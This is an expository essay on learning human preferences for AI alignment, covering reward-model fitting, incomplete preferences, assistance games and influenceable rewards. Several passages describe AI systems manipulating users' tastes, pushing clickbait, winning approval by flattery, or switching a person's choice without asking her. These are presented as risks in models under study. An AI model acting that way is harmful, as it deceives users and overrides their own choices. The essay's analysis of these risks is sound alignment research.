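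Murawski and Bossaerts knew what the participants in their knapsack experiment were paid to maximise, so they could measure how far each person fell short. But the errors people make when filling a knapsack may differ from those they make when choosing a career, and nobody has a list of correct rewards for careers. Even in simple tasks, the correct answers depend on a normative assumption, such as that drivers do not want to hit obstacles. That assumption is hard to doubt, so the assumptions needed can be quite modest.

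One could also derive the assumptions from evolution by treating biases as efficient shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly equates people's goals with evolution's.

Every model of human error will be somewhat wrong, and even a small mistake in the model can sometimes do a lot of harm. Suppose that job B's letter went to the job-seeker's spam folder, and she took job A over job C without knowing about B. An observer who thinks she saw all three offers will infer that her weight on pay is at least 5/9 and that she prefers A to B. But her choice shows only that her weight is at least 0.4. If it is 0.45, job B is worth 6.2 to her and job A only 5.25, so she would prefer B, and the observer gets this wrong even though his only mistake was to assume she had seen B's offer.

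Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied mistakes about which options a person has, and found that these can be catastrophic in some cases. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduce them. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes inference from behaviour as potentially "highly brittle" when the model is wrong.

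Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails, rather than trying to build a better model. They think removing every error from a model of human behaviour will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow settings. If they are right, an observer needs some idea of how wrong his model is before he can trust the preferences he infers with it.

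### Purified preferences

Economists who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences face the same problem. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers.

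Suppose one student would give both answers. Perhaps the mug is worth $3.12 to her, and a fear of losing things raises her selling price. Perhaps it is worth $7.12, and she cannot appreciate a mug until she has one. Or perhaps neither answer is a mistake, and she values a mug more once it is hers. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these are three pairs of planner and reward function, and each pair fits both answers.

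Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a cautious method for such cases. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. If the person chooses one option over another under all ancillary conditions, the first counts as better for her. Otherwise the economist does not rank them. The mug is then better for the student than $3 and worse than $8, but the economist does not rank it against $5.

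To reduce such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made in conditions that impair a person's attention or her ability to process information or do what she intends. If ownership impaired the student's judgement, the economist could discard her selling price and conclude that the mug is worth $3.12 to her. But he would need a reason to think that ownership impaired her judgement rather than improved it, and the prices do not provide one.

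Other economists go further and try to reconstruct the whole ranking that a person would have acted on without errors. Cass Sunstein and Thaler, for example, compare people's decisions with those they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this *preference purification* in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, which causes the person's mistakes. They see no psychological evidence that this inner agent exists, and they say nobody explains how it reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

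They illustrate this with Joe, who chooses whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They then imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but may still have no way to decide which matters more. If so, the SuperReasoner makes no error of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

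This part of their argument questions whether a complete ranking exists. They also have an objection that applies even if it does, which is that economists often have no evidence for the errors they correct. One of their examples is the *Allais paradox*, which involves two choices between gambles:

- In the first, one gamble gives $500,000 for certain. The other gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
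- In the second, one gamble gives an 11% chance of $500,000. The other gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. No one who maximises expected utility could have both of these preferences strictly. If u(5), u(25) and u(0) are the utilities of $500,000, $2,500,000 and nothing, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u(5) is greater than 0.10 × u(25) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second implies the reverse inequality.

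Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a way to correct such answers, for example when a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risks. They first describe the patient's answers with a model in which people give probabilities distorted weights, so that a rise from 99% to 100% counts for more than a rise from 10% to 11%. They then replace the distorted weights with the real probabilities and use the corrected model to choose the treatment.

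Infante and colleagues reply that people facing the Allais paradox have just read the probabilities and do not misjudge them. They choose *as if* they misjudged them, compared with someone who maximises expected utility, but this describes their choices, not an error in their reasoning. A doctor who has to decide quickly may still find the corrected model useful, as Bleichrodt and colleagues say. Infante and colleagues do not object to tidying the data this way, which they call *regularisation*, provided nobody claims to have found what the patient really preferred.

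Purification may not require the inner agent. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which roughly concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that economists can base purification on structural rationality without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside anyone. This answers the psychological objection, but it may not produce a unique ranking. The student's two prices would fit together if they were equal, whether at $3.12, $7.12 or any amount in between.

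Purification works best when there is an independent standard for what counts as a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept one such case, in which energy companies sell the same product on different, complicated tariffs and many customers fail to choose the cheapest. An economist who calls this a mistake has to assume that people would rather pay less for the same electricity, and few customers would dispute that.

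## What observed choices show when there is no preference

Suppose the job-seeker has no ranking of jobs A and B, not even a hidden one. According to claim 3, no computer can then derive her utility function. But a program that fits utility functions to people's choices always returns one, so we need to ask what that function describes.

Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a person's choices reveal their preferences straightforwardly only if those preferences are complete.

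### From frequencies to scores

Researchers often turn comparisons into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers who train chatbots with RLHF commonly use it to fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two outputs people would choose. It gives each option X a score s(X) and sets the probability that a person chooses X over Y at

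P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Read the other way, the formula turns the frequency p with which someone chooses X over Y into a difference in score:

s(X) − s(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The same curve described how often the noisily rational job-seeker stayed late at work. It is also the two-option case of Luce's formula for menus of any size, which Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) discuss in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. Each option has a positive number, and the probability of choosing it is its number divided by the sum of the numbers for all options on the menu. Using e^s(X) as the number for X gives the Bradley-Terry model for two options.

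### Three pairs of jobs

Suppose the job-seeker's weight on pay is no more definite than "between 0.4 and 0.7". Whenever she has to choose, a weight from this range comes to mind, with every value equally likely, and she takes the job that scores higher at that weight.

Job A beats job B when the weight is above 5/9. The stretch from 5/9 to 0.7 makes up 13/27 of the range, so she takes A in 48% of choices. The difference in score is ln(13/14), or −0.07, so an analyst would conclude that the two jobs are almost equally good for her.

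A+ is job A with a pay score of 8.5 instead of 8. It beats A at every weight, so she always takes it over A. No finite difference in score produces 100%, but if the analyst enters a cautious 99%, A+ is 4.6 points above A. Since A is only 0.07 points below B, A+ should be about 4.5 points above B, and she should take it over B in 99% of choices. In fact she takes it in only 11/19 of choices, or 58%, because A+ beats B only when the weight is above 10/19, or about 0.526.

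The analyst could instead fit all three pairs together. If he has the same number of choices from each pair, the scores that make her choices most probable give the frequencies in the last column.

| Choice | How often she makes it | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 48% | 33% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 85% |
| A+ over B | 58% | 73% |

Each figure is off by about 15 percentage points. The fitted scores imply that she would choose B over A two times in three, although she chooses them about equally often.

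The analyst would not have noticed a problem with data on A and B alone, because some difference in score matches any single frequency strictly between 0% and 100%. With three jobs, two differences in score have to match three frequencies, and no two differences can match the frequencies observed here.

Even the 48% depends on how someone asks the question, because a question may bring only some weights to mind, as may happen in preference reversals. If only weights between 0.55 and 0.7 come to mind, she takes A in 26/27 of choices, or 96%, and the analyst concludes that she strongly prefers it. If only weights between 0.4 and 0.55 come to mind, she never takes A.

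### Other people who would give the same answers

The poor fit shows that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe her choices, but it doesn't show that she lacks a preference. Another woman could have a definite weight on pay each day, with the weights spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.7 over the year. She would have a complete ranking of the jobs on any given day, yet an observer who asked her one question a day would get the same three frequencies.

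A crowd of people who all have definite preferences but disagree with each other would produce the same results. Suppose a thousand people each have a fixed weight, with the weights spread evenly over the same range, and each person answers one question about each pair. About 48% choose A over B, everyone chooses A+ over A, and about 58% choose A+ over B. This matters for RLHF because developers usually pool the judgements of many annotators. A reward model that fits badly may therefore reflect annotators who disagree, annotators who can't decide, or both.

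Ok and Tserenjigmid prove a more general result about *additive random utility*, a standard family of models in which each option's utility gets a random error at every choice and the person picks the option with the highest total. They show that such a person always chooses as if she had a possibly incomplete preference and picked at random among her maximal options. We therefore can't tell from her choices alone whether her utilities fluctuate or her preferences are incomplete.

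### Why a rational person looks careless

Benavoli and colleagues work out what an observer sees when he forces a rational person to choose between options that she can't compare. They give her two utility functions, which for the job-seeker can be the scores for pay and free time. When someone forces her to choose, she combines them with a weight that varies around an average t with a small spread τ. Let d₁ be X's lead over Y on pay and d₂ its lead on free time, either of which may be negative. The probability that she chooses X is then approximately

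Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is X's lead at her average weight. The denominator is the amount of noise, which grows with |d₁ − d₂|, the difference in how strongly the two considerations favour X.

Job A scores 4 higher than B on pay and 5 lower on free time, so |d₁ − d₂| is 9. A+ scores 0.5 higher than A on pay and the same on free time, so |d₁ − d₂| is 0.5. Her choices between A and B are therefore eighteen times as noisy as those between A+ and A. Even draws from 0.4 to 0.7 have an average weight of 0.55 and a spread of 0.087. With these values, the formula gives 47% for A over B, 61% for A+ over B and almost 100% for A+ over A. These are close to the true frequencies, so letting the noise vary corrects most of the Bradley-Terry model's error.

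An observer who doesn't know that she has two utility functions will think she has one and makes mistakes. She looks *boundedly rational*, although she never takes a job that is worse by both functions. The proof relies on the weight having a particular bell-shaped distribution with a small spread, but Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of resolving the conflict also make a rational person look boundedly rational.

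The formula predicts her choices well, but its average weight doesn't represent a preference of hers. At the average weight of 0.55, job B is worth 5.80 and job A 5.75, so a program that used the average to advise her would recommend B. If her range had been 0.42 to 0.72, the average would have been 0.57 and the program would have recommended A. She has no preference between the jobs in either case, and the recommendation depends on the midpoint of her range, which has no special importance to her.

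### Whether a machine should ask her

This kind of noise can affect whether a machine consults the job-seeker. In an *assistance game*, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. Suppose she is about to accept job A, and an assistant program has found job B. The program can switch her to B without asking, do nothing, or *defer* to her by proposing B and letting her decide.

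Suppose the program assigns B a value to her of 5.80 and A a value of 5.75, with no uncertainty about either, but still predicts that she will choose A 48% of the time. Switching her to B is worth 5.80, while asking her is worth about 5.78, because the program treats every choice of A as a small mistake. It therefore switches her without asking.

Now suppose the program thinks B is equally likely to be worth 4.8 or 6.8 to her, and expects her to pick the better job nine times in ten. Switching without asking is still worth 5.8 on average. Asking is worth about 6.2, because she will usually keep A if B is worse.

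Benavoli and colleagues prove this pattern in general, building on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. Asking a perfectly rational person is never worse for the machine than acting alone. If the person makes mistakes, asking can be best only if the machine is uncertain about her utilities. In 1,000 simulations where a machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred.

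Forced choices make a rational person look as if she makes mistakes, so a machine that is certain of its estimate will never ask her. Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion that alignment methods based on forced choices are "flawed from the start" seems too strong, because deferring to her fails outright only for a machine with no uncertainty. An uncertain machine may still ask, though it has less reason to than if it knew she was rational. Forcing a choice also does little harm when one option is clearly better than the other, as A+ is better than A.

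They propose letting her say that she can't compare the options, and giving each option a list of values instead of a single number. If the list contains a job's worth at weights of 0.4 and 0.7, job B has (6.4, 5.2) and job A has (5.0, 6.5). One option beats another only if both of its numbers are higher, so neither job beats the other. Under this rule, even if the machine is certain of a rational person's utilities, deferring to her is never *dominated*, meaning that no other action beats it.

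This result is weaker than it may appear, because the new rule removes a reason against asking her without giving the program a reason to ask. When the program proposes B, she keeps A, because B is not better on both numbers. Asking therefore yields (5.0, 6.5) and switching her without asking yields (6.4, 5.2), and neither dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine stays undecided in such cases and takes no action, and they expect it to defer more often because several utilities are harder to estimate than one. To make sure it asks, a designer would have to add a rule, such as one requiring it to consult her whenever neither option dominates.

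Benavoli and colleagues also show that, with a single utility function, a machine that is certain of a person's utilities never consults her if sending a message carries any penalty, even when she is perfectly rational, because it can already predict her answer. They suggest that people who want machines to consult them should not penalise the messages.

### Lisbon or Barcelona

Wang makes a more basic objection to learning values from choices. A traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may be unable to compare the two cities and simply pick Lisbon, or may have found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon by deliberating. An AI system trained on the traveller's choices can't distinguish these cases, so Wang thinks it can't reliably learn the traveller's values. Wang adds that choice behaviour alone can't clearly separate a gap in someone's preferences from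 equality or uncertainty.

This is right about a single choice. But economists can learn more by comparing choices from different menus. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006), Eliaz and Ok argue that choices can sometimes distinguish someone who is indifferent from someone who can't decide. They start from the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a version of Samuelson's consistency condition that lets a person accept more than one option from a menu. Say that X *holds its own* against Y if she would accept X from some menu that also contains Y. The two axioms then differ in one word:

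- Under the weak axiom, she must accept X from a menu if X holds its own against *some* option that she accepts from it.
- Under Eliaz and Ok's axiom, she must accept X only if it holds its own against *every* option that she accepts from the menu.

Suppose the job-seeker repeatedly chooses from a menu of A, A+ and B, sometimes taking A+ and sometimes B, but never A. When the choice is only between A and B, she takes A 48% of the time. She therefore violates the weak axiom, which requires her to sometimes choose A from the larger menu too. Eliaz and Ok's axiom would require this only if she also sometimes chose A when A+ was available, which she never does. Her choices satisfy that axiom, so an incomplete preference can explain them.

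Eliaz and Ok count a person as indifferent between two options only if the person treats them alike in comparison with everything else. Jobs A and B don't meet this condition, because the person always chooses A+ over A but only sometimes chooses it over B. This is the small improvement test using choices instead of questions about preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example with the same pattern, which no complete ranking fits. They find it much more reasonable to suppose the person can't compare B with either A or A+.

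An observer could test Wang's traveller in the same way by adding a trip to Lisbon with a slightly cheaper hotel. If the traveller always takes the cheaper trip over the original Lisbon trip, but sometimes chooses Barcelona over either, then neither indifference between the cities nor a fixed preference that the traveller always follows can explain the choices. So Wang underestimates what choices can reveal about equality.

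The method has several weaknesses, though:

- *It depends on the menu.* If the only jobs are A, B and C, the job-seeker always takes both A and B over C, so A and B pass the test for indifference. The observer discovers the gap only if someone offers A+ or something like it. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) makes a related point, that Eliaz and Ok's way of separating indifference from indecision places no further restriction on the choices themselves. Another economist could describe the same choices without separating them that way.
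- *One slip can change the result.* The version for repeated choices considers only whether she ever takes an option, not how often. If she once took A over A+ by mistake, and took A once from the menu of three, her choices would be compatible with indifference among all three jobs. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore regard the test as necessary but not sufficient.
- *It assumes that preferences are transitive.* Someone whose indifference is not transitive, like the drinker with the thousand cups of coffee, could also be indifferent between B and each version of A while preferring A+ to A. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds signs of both incompleteness and intransitivity in its experimental data, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows for both.

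The test also can't exclude fluctuating tastes, for the reasons given above, so Wang is right that a gap can look like something else. It also can't identify a preference that someone formed by deliberating. If the traveller varies between the cities for a while and then always chooses Lisbon, that suggests something changed, but an observer can't tell whether the traveller formed a preference or discovered one they already had.

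### Questions that allow other answers

Since choices leave these possibilities open, developers might ask different questions, most simply by letting people accept both options. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them choose as many items as they liked. One menu, selected at random, determined what they received. Someone who had chosen only some of its items could take one of those and keep all her cash, but lost some cash if she switched to one she had not chosen. Someone who had chosen every item received one at random, which an indifferent person would not mind.

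Participants chose both items from 16% of the two-item menus. Of the 100 participants whose choices were reasonably close to maximising a utility function, 83% had at least one tie in the ranking that fitted them best, and making them choose a single item would have hidden those ties.

But Gerasimou's method assumes that people have complete rankings, so someone who can't decide and accepts both will look indifferent. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), on a French university admissions platform, describes indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information, and shows that confusing the two can change the resulting ranking. An analyst who records A and B as tied and knows that A+ beats A has to conclude that A+ beats B, which is false of the job-seeker.

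People can also be allowed to put off choosing. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) studied people who had this option. Many departed from utility maximisation by deferring, even if the choices they did make were consistent. The paper reports that a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explains most of this behaviour better than a complete ranking does. In the model, a person takes an option if she prefers it to everything else on the menu and otherwise defers. The job-seeker would take A+ over A but put off choosing between A and B.

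People also defer because they are tired, because they hope to learn more or because every option is bad. Wang is sceptical about adding "incommensurable" to the possible answers for a similar reason. Most people don't have the concept and may confuse it with indifference or uncertainty, and a small group of trained experts would not represent everyone else.

However, annotators don't need the concept. They could say "I can't choose", and the developer could then apply the small improvement test by making one answer slightly better. This would take more time, but only for pairs that people decline to rank. The chatbot still has to give an answer, but if the annotator really prefers neither, it can give either one without going against her preferences.

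Developers could also repeat questions. In the example, asking about each pair ten times, for thirty questions in all, would usually expose the problem. Under the scores that made A+ nearly certain to beat B, the chance of her choosing B four or more times out of ten would be only a few in a million, but she actually chooses B about four times in ten on average. However, people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, and annotators are expensive.

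Agranov and Ortoleva note that people vary their choices even when they get no feedback and when only one choice counts for payment. In those settings, people can't be trying options to learn about them or spreading their bets across questions. Their choices could still vary because of mistakes, fluctuating tastes or gaps in their preferences.

The last remedy, which Wang suggests, is for the program to learn several reward models instead of one, each with slightly different weights. It would then treat a choice as hard whenever the models ranked the options differently, just as a set of utility functions represents a gap in a person's ranking.

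Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it. Several reward models would be slower and more expensive than one, and they might disagree because the developers had too little data. Wang stresses that such uncertainty is different from a gap in someone's values, but the disagreement between models looks the same in both cases.

Benavoli and colleagues show in a simulation that a program can learn several utility functions at once. They gave it 100 choices by an artificial person with two utilities, who could keep more than one option when the utilities conflicted. The program recovered both functions, apart from changes of scale that leave the choices the same. But the researchers had specified in advance that there were two functions and how the person used them to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because other assumptions about how the person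 chooses would have led to other utilities.

### What a computer can derive

*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) proposes replacing an incomplete preference with the complete one whose choices across all possible menus differ least from the original's. If we simply count the jobs that each ranking wrongly accepts or rejects, the best ranking of A, A+ and B puts A+ and B level, with A below them. This ranking gives the right choices from every menu except the one containing only A and B, where it wrongly excludes A. It may be a sensible substitute if a program can handle only one ranking, but it does not show that the job-seeker prefers B to A.

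An observer can also find the limits of her range of weights on pay by keeping job B fixed and changing job A. If he lowers A's pay score far enough, she always takes B, and she starts to take A occasionally only when its pay score rises above about 6.14. The jobs tie at that score if the weight on pay is 0.7, so 0.7 is the top of her range. If he then returns A's pay score to 8 and raises its free-time score, she stops taking B once that score passes about 5.33, which gives the bottom of her range, 0.4. Locating both limits would take many questions, and they may be blurred, since it is hard to believe that anyone's range ends at exactly 0.7.

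Claim 3 therefore holds for the comparison between A and B. Any single utility function has to rank them, if only as equal, and if the job-seeker has no ranking of them, more data can't make that part of the function true of her. But this computer would still infer the limits of her weight and every comparison for which all the weights between those limits give the same ranking, whereas Buchanan's wording suggests that a computer would infer nothing.

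The computer could not infer from her choices alone that she lacks a preference between A and B, because the woman whose weighting changes every morning would start taking A and stop taking B at the same two points. This second woman has a utility function on any given day, and a computer given that day's weighting could derive it.

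## Helping people whose preferences are still forming

An economist who finds that a job-seeker has no ranking of jobs A and B can simply report this, but a careers adviser has to do more, because the job-seeker has come to him for help and what he tells her may affect which job she comes to prefer. This also applies to a program that does the adviser's work. If she later says she is happy with the job, that may only show that the help changed her preferences.

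### When the person knows what she wants

Designers of helpful machines often start from the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out in detail. A person and a machine act in the same surroundings, and both receive the person's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what she wants. She observes θ at the start, and it never changes. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. It doesn't adopt her wants, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it will make her some without wanting any itself.

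Because the two share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she first makes two items of office supplies, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.52:

- If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine infers that θ is somewhere above a half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8.
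- If she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00. But a machine that expects her to teach will infer that she wants a mixture and make 50 of each, worth 50.

She gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as one would alone is not, in general, the best way to teach a machine.

The lesson works only if the person already has a θ. Someone who has never considered how much she values paperclips might also make one of each, and the machine would wrongly infer that she has a θ close to a half. The mistake does little harm here, since making 50 of each is a sensible hedge.

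Later work still assumes that the person has defined preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, but the person's behaviour depends on a reward she already has. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise starts from an objective that the human knows and the robot does not. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), θ may differ from one round to the next, but in each round it is the person's private information. An assistance game can therefore model preferences that change, but not preferences the person has yet to form.

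### Learning what she likes by trying it

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows her own reward. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a player must learn by trial and error which of several arms pays best. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm each round, an assisting machine decides which arm she actually gets, and she experiences the result. The machine sees her requests but not her rewards.

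A machine can easily help someone who already knows the best option. If she asks for that option more often than any other, the machine can supply whatever she has requested most often so far, and its expected losses stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

The same policy can trap someone who is still learning. Suppose a woman is choosing how to exercise on Saturdays. A walk is always worth 5 to her. A swim is worth 2 on a bad day and 10 on a good day. Good and bad days are equally likely, so a swim is worth 6 on average. Her first swim falls on a bad day. She concludes that swimming is worth 2 and asks for walks from then on, and the machine keeps booking them. A machine designed to account for her learning would book a few more swims.

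Chan and colleagues prove that such a machine can succeed if she asks most often for the option with the best average so far, which is a fairly weak condition. The machine schedules every option repeatedly, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise supplies what she has requested most. In the long run she gets the best option almost all the time.

They also ran 50-round simulations with four options that each paid 1 or 0. When the machine wrongly assumed that the simulated person already knew what she liked and only made random slips, its help was worse than no help for four of five learning strategies. For a person who usually took the option that had done best so far, help based on the right model raised the total reward by about 2.1, and help based on the wrong one lowered it by about 4.0. In a version where the machine moved first, it learned to try options on her behalf, watch what she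 chose, and then supply that.

A worse learner can be easier to help. One simulated person repeated any option that had just rewarded her and switched after any that had not. She did poorly alone because a single bad result drove her away from the best option. But her next request revealed exactly what the last result had been, so the machine could do the learning for her. With its help, she scored 3.5 less than she would have by always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best strategy without help. Nobody knows how far this applies to real people, who rarely follow such simple rules.

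Chan and colleagues describe their subject as people who "haven't figured out what they want yet". That could mean people who don't yet know their own preferences or people whose preferences are still unformed, but the model covers only the first group. Each option's average reward is fixed before anyone tries it. Swimming was worth 6 to the woman before she tried it, so there was a right answer for her to find, and the simulations can measure how far she fell short of it. After enough walks and swims, she will reach the same conclusion whichever she tried first.

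Suppose a new choir member has no view on whether she would rather sing the tune or a harmony, and would come to love whichever part she sang for a term. The choirmaster has no fixed average to estimate, because the order in which she tries the parts determines what she ends up preferring. Whichever part he gives her, she will say afterwards that he chose well. Nobody can measure how far she has fallen short until someone decides which of her possible later tastes to use as the standard.

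The choirmaster could test whether singers are discovering their preferences or forming them by starting similar singers on different parts, letting them all try both and seeing whether their views converge.

### Influence on what she wants

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) build a model in which θ can change at each step and the machine's actions affect how it changes. θ covers the person's whole state of mind, including her beliefs and moods, so she may judge the same event differently under different values of θ. The machine can follow a plan that is best by every θ she might come to have. If no such plan exists, they call the situation *normatively ambiguous*.

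Suppose a woman values P at 5 and Q at 3, and a program could influence her to value P at 1 and Q at 9. The program is comparing two plans.

| Plan | Worth by her earlier tastes | Worth by her later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and supply P | 5 | 1 |
| Influence her and supply Q | 3 | 9 |

The first plan is better by her earlier tastes, and the second is better by her later ones. The program can't choose between them by comparing 9 with 5, because a unit of worth may not mean the same thing before and after her tastes change.

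We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence would be good. Many people would call it education if P is a pop song and Q an opera, but most would call it manipulation if P is chess and Q is online gambling. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story in one of their examples and keeping the mathematics the same.

If her earlier tastes are unformed, the middle column of the table is blank, and only the tastes the program would produce rank P against Q. The program's influence then overrides nothing, but this does not show that it is harmless. Suppose a different campaign would leave her valuing P at 9 and Q at 1. Each campaign, followed by the option it promotes, would be worth 9 to the person she had become. Her later approval therefore gives the program no reason to run one campaign rather than the other.

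But a person's earlier preferences are rarely completely undefined. The job-seeker has not ranked jobs A and B, but she prefers both to job C. An adviser who talked her into C would be working against a preference she already has, whatever she said afterwards.

### Eight standards for a helper

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a program could follow when tastes change. To apply them to P and Q, suppose the program spends one week either influencing the woman or leaving her alone, then supplies P or Q the next week. Suppose also that without the program her tastes would stay the same and she would get P for herself.

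| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Result for P and Q | What it can lead to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her tastes at each moment | Influence her | Making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her tastes at the end | Influence her | Any influence that she will approve of afterwards |
| Initial reward | Her tastes at the start | Leave her alone | Holding her to old tastes, even if she comes to hate the result |
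| Natural shifts reward | The tastes she would have had without the program | Leave her alone | Influence that those tastes happen to favour |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her tastes at each moment, but the program may not alter how they develop | Leave her alone | Hardly any action at all |
| Myopic reward | Her present tastes, looking one step ahead | No reason to influence her | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
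| Privileged reward | One set of tastes that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Whatever the chosen tastes favour |
| ParetoUD | Every set of tastes she might have | Leave her alone | Doing nothing whenever her possible tastes conflict |

Going by a person's initial tastes can lead a program to change her, even though it looks like the safest way to avoid manipulating her. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life if he became one. A program that went by his initial tastes would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

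A program that follows real-time reward can have more reason to influence people when it plans further ahead. Suppose the campaign for Q annoys the woman, which lowers her reward by 10 once, and she then gets 9 a week instead of 5. A program that counts only two weeks of benefits will leave her alone, because the gain of 8 is smaller than the loss of 10. A program that counts three weeks will influence her, because the gain is 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible sets of tastes. If a lasting change would raise her average reward above anything she could get without it, the program will make the change as long as it plans far enough ahead. But short-sighted programs aren't safe either, since clickbait raises reward immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

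ParetoUD is one of their own proposals. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of tastes the person might come to have. Among such plans, the program chooses one that it cannot make better by some of those tastes without making it worse by others. Supplying Q is not unambiguously desirable because, by the woman's earlier tastes, Q is worth only 3 and P, which she would have had anyway, is worth 5.

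This protection depends on what would have happened without the program. If she would have got neither P nor Q, and getting nothing is worth 0 to her, then both plans are better than doing nothing by both sets of tastes, and ParetoUD allows either. ParetoUD also gives little guidance when her earlier tastes are unformed, since they can't rank a plan above or below doing nothing. If designers require a plan to be acceptable by every set of tastes, the program can't influence her tastes, but if they ignore the unformed ones, they judge the plan only by tastes the program created.

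Carroll and colleagues think that existing systems resemble the more permissive standards, though they admit that the comparison is simplified. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click expresses the user's tastes at that moment. RLHF is close to final reward, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, and the chatbot may win their approval by flattering them. Developers can also make the opposite mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that they train a model on judgements collected at one time, so the model keeps pursuing what people wanted then while its users change.

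The analysis assumes that the program knows every set of tastes the person might have and how each action would change them, so more data would not remove the conflict. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best plan will work everywhere, but they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage without such a definition when they help friends whose tastes are changing.

### Governing how preferences form

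Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to regulate the influence itself. They argue that a program can't avoid shaping what people want, since even the layout of a screen makes some options easier to notice than others. On their proposal, a program tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* It must limit conflict between her immediate wants, her practical goals, her sense of who she is and her deeper values.
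- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* Her tastes must stay within a set distance of those she would have had under some baseline, which might be no program at all or, in education, a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
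- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Once the woman values Q at 9, she will look back on the campaign with approval.

A limit on distance is also hard to set. Suppose designers measure a change in her tastes by adding up the changes in the two values. The full move from 5 and 3 to 1 and 9 is a distance of 10. But P and Q are level at 4.2 each after a fifth of the move, a distance of 2, so any limit above 2 lets the program reverse her ranking. If her tastes are unformed, the designers also have no starting point to measure from.

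Kanwal and Tran's formula also compares *expected* tastes. Suppose the job-seeker's weight on pay would be 0.5 without the program, and the program would push it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The expected weight is 0.5 either way, so the formula measures no influence, even though the program is certain to change her weight. Designers could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

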